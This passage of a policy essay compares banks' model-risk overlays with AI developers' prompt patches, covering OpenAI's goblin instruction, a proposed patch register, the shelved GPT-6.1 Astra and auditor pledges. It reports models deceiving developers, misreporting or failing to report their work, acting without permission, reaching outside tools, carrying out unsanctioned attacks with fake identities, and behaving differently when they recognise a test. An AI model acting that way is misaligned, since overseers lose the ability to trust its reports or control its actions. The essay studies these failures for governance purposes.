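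The boundaries depend on how the variables moved together. If the data included years of high unemployment and years of high interest rates, but no year with both, a year with both is outside the boundaries even though neither figure is new.

Boundaries like these seem very hard to draw for a language model, because its training data cover almost every subject and no simple scale shows whether a new request is inside or outside the range. Drawing them for a patch is easier, because somebody tested it in particular conditions. The developer could list the languages, the tools and the longest conversation it tested, then measure how much real use falls outside the list. The list would also need to include combinations, since a team may have tested long conversations in English and short ones in Korean but no long ones in Korean.

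Even a careful list would miss some failures. The appointment assistant that Lei and colleagues tested did badly on questions disguised as part of a compliance audit. Those questions were not unusually long and could have been in a language the developer had tested, so these boundaries would have given no warning.

### An entry for the goblin instruction

OpenAI has been unusually open about the goblin instruction, so it is a good test of how much of a register entry an outsider could complete. OpenAI posted the Codex prompt on GitHub, so the instruction's text is public. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, it also bars mention of gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The removal condition and review trigger in the table are suggestions.

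| Field | Entry | Did OpenAI publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | GPT-5.5 brings up goblins and other creatures in metaphors | Yes |
| Patch | An instruction in the Codex developer prompt | Yes |
| Cause | A reward for the "Nerdy" personality; the habit then spread in training | Yes |
| Planned repair | Remove the reward and filter the training data for later models | Yes |
| Owner | Unknown | No |
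| Unpatched rate in Codex | Unknown | No |
| Patched rate in Codex | Unknown | No |
| Removal condition | A later model, without the instruction, mentions creatures no more often than models did before GPT-5.1 | No |
| Trigger for review | OpenAI wants to keep the instruction for the next model | No |

OpenAI may have all of this in its internal records. The entry explains the cause well, which auditors often found missing at banks, but its measurements are weak. OpenAI's figures for goblin mentions come from ChatGPT, where many conversations aren't about code, so they are a poor guide to how often Codex mentions goblins.

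An outsider could measure both rates. OpenAI's command for launching Codex without the instruction deletes every line of the prompt that contains the word "goblins" and leaves the rest unchanged, which allows a fair comparison. A researcher could give GPT-5.5 the same 1,000 coding tasks with the full prompt and with the shortened one, then search the answers for creature words. If the rates were 2% without the instruction and 0.1% with it, the researcher would expect to find creature words in about 20 answers without the instruction and one with it.

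The removal condition needs a baseline, because some people ask about goblins and zero mentions would be a silly target.

These gaps matter little for goblins, but they would be serious in an entry for GPT-6.2's failure to report obstacles, because a company could not work out how often to check the agent's reports.

### Restricting a model, and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra

Some defects are too serious to patch. When a bank finds a significant deficiency in a model, SS1/23 expects it to consider restricting the model's use, either by allowing it only under strict controls or by prohibiting it for certain purposes. The bank should also record the problem and track the repair. If a model keeps missing its performance targets but the bank wants to keep using it, the bank should treat this as a temporary exception, with an overlay in place and senior managers' support.

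OpenAI did something similar in September 2026 when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which summarises the original Wall Street Journal report, describes two kinds of problem. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to access outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

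In banking terms, OpenAI had set a limit on poor performance and GPT-6.1 had exceeded it. OpenAI could instead have released the model with patches, such as an instruction to report its actions accurately. It chose that kind of patch two months later for GPT-6.2, which had failed to report obstacles. The two decisions are consistent if GPT-6.2's defect was much smaller. It probably was, since GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. An instruction would also have been a weak remedy for GPT-6.1, which tended to go beyond what people had asked for.

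Withholding a model does not repair it. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on these failings, so GPT-6.2 may well share it. In a register, the entry for GPT-6.1 would stay open until tests of its successor, run without the Codex instructions, showed that deception and overstepping had fallen.

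An unreleased model can also do damage inside the company. One of the two Anthropic models that broke into real systems during security tests was an unreleased research model. Under SS1/23, a bank would have to state which uses it had prohibited, and "no public release" would not address many other uses.

Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should make it, because each has strong financial reasons to release its best model. The ECB's finding that more profitable banks had larger overlays gives this argument some support, since profits may also have influenced a judgement that was supposed to be about risk.

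Banks need approval to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA oversees provisions more loosely, by reading auditors' reports afterwards and pressing banks to improve. Requiring governments to approve each AI release would resemble the system for capital. The evidence on overlays comes from provisions, where known faults often lasted for years.

### Where the parallel fails

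A bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid or defaulted, so it can compare its losses with its forecast, though many banks did not do this for their overlays. But AI failures, such as a coding agent's false report, may never be discovered.

Rare failures are even harder to test for. Ruling out a disaster that happens once in a million sessions would take the three million tests calculated above. A popular product has enough real sessions, but they help only if somebody would recognise the failure, and the developer may replace the model before it happens. So although a bank can say in 2026 whether an overlay from 2021 was about right, an AI developer may never know whether a patch against a rare disaster was necessary.

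A provision is also a single amount of money, whereas a language model's behaviour is open-ended. A patch can reduce one failure and increase another, and no single total measures the net effect.

Even tests of what sounds like the same tendency can give conflicting results about which model is better. In OpenAI's unpatched test of whether models went beyond their authorised targets, GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in its own simulations, the UK's AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, as Jackson reports. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments arguing against accurate security reviews. A register that gave one unpatched rate for "exceeds its authority" would mislead readers whichever result it used, so every rate needs the name of its test beside it.

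A language model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas borrowers don't change their behaviour because a bank is back-testing its model. AISI noted that GPT-6 Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

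If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its failure rate without the patch will look low and the patch will look unnecessary. The developer could then follow its removal rule exactly and still remove a patch that real users need. For a harmless defect, the developer could check by removing the patch from a small share of real sessions and counting the failures. Doing this for a dangerous defect would be irresponsible, so patches over serious misalignment should probably stay in place longer than the test results alone would justify.

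Banks also have supervisors with legal powers. The PRA expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk, and it hears from the bank's auditors every year. Even so, more than two years after SS1/23 came out, auditors told the PRA that banks would need several more years to comply fully. AI developers who adopted similar rules voluntarily would face less pressure, and would probably be slowest to comply with the parts that cost the most or could delay a launch.

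### What developers publish

Several developers now publish system prompts, including Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI (for Codex). *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, Tech Policy Press, 2026) warns regulators against treating this text as evidence that a system is safe. A prompt shows what the developer wants from the model. Whether the model complies depends on the wording, the task, the length of the conversation and the other safeguards, and compliance may differ even between models of the same family.

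They foresee two problems if regulators judge prompts by their wording. A regulator could certify a developer's good intentions while the model ignores them. A company could also write an admirable prompt for the regulator, then use further training to produce quite different behaviour. Some wording would be hard to judge anyway. Recent American rules, for example, call for models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and people disagree about what those terms require.

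Experiments by Mu and colleagues and by Lei and colleagues support this argument, since sensible instructions often failed in both. However, a prompt can be useful evidence of a defect even if it isn't evidence of safety. For example, if a prompt forbids a coding tool to mention pigeons, the tool had probably been mentioning them.

Neumann and colleagues would expand prompt documentation to include version history, the reason for each change, who approved it and which products it applies to. They also want developers to test how reliably the prompt works in several languages, count unnecessary refusals, and repeat the tests after every update. Their proposal is close to what the PRA expects for overlays, but it lacks a removal condition and a trigger for prolonged use. An AI register should take both from the banking rules.

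System cards contain some of these test results, and developers increasingly report on the model separately from its filters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats the model's refusals and the classifiers around it as different layers of protection. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Readers also need to know whether a published result applies to the system they are using. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six companies that host models, and found none where an outsider could trace a safety evaluation all the way to the system users get. A catch rate is of little use to a customer who cannot tell whether the developer has since changed the prompt or the filter.

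Changes that people don't usually think of as patches can cause the same problems. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara discusses compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A compressed model can pass the usual short tests and still give more biased answers when it writes at length. Ferrara wants evaluators to record the precision and configuration of whatever they test. A patch register needs the same information so that others can repeat its measurements.

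### Codes, guidance and auditors

The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI's practices fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian law on transparency in frontier AI. Developers can follow the EU code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The framework applies to models above legal thresholds of computing power and accompanies OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which deals with the most serious risks.

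Because both frameworks focus on severe risks, they may well not cover everyday patches. For example, a developer could comply with both and still keep no record of an instruction that suppresses false progress reports, since such reports are not catastrophic.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day news of GPT-6.1 came out, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The aim is a safety case, a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in the nuclear and aviation industries. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet match those industries' rigour. Its guidelines include investigating misalignment incidents, which would introduce the root-cause analysis that banks often skipped. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also covers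 later stages, including monitoring models in use and disclosing incidents.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance that had been the standard in American banking. It lists overlays among the possible responses when a model stops performing as expected, but for now it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to decide for themselves which controls to apply to those systems.

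The new guidance is also weaker than SS1/23 for the models it does cover. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices. The exclusion of AI may be temporary. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the regulators behind the guidance, announces an upcoming request for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

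SS1/23 has a broader definition of a model that allows for non-numerical outputs, so it seems to cover a language model that a UK bank uses for important decisions. But the duties would fall on the bank, not on the developer that wrote the patches.

The newest American commitments do apply to developers. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed that by 31 December 2026 they will form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date they will announce how they plan to introduce internal controls, which are meant partly to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their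 compliance by then.

The labs' pledges to hire auditors are the closest thing AI has to the auditors' reports that revealed so much about overlays, but they are much looser. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

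The auditors' usefulness will depend largely on their access. They would need a full list of the patches, the results with and without each one, and permission to switch patches off and run their own tests. To judge whether a developer has found the cause of a defect, they would also need to see training data and rewards, which companies guard closely. The reported commitments do not guarantee any of this. Banks' auditors were able to report missing root-cause analysis because they had seen how the banks produced their overlays and had a supervisor, the PRA, to report it to.
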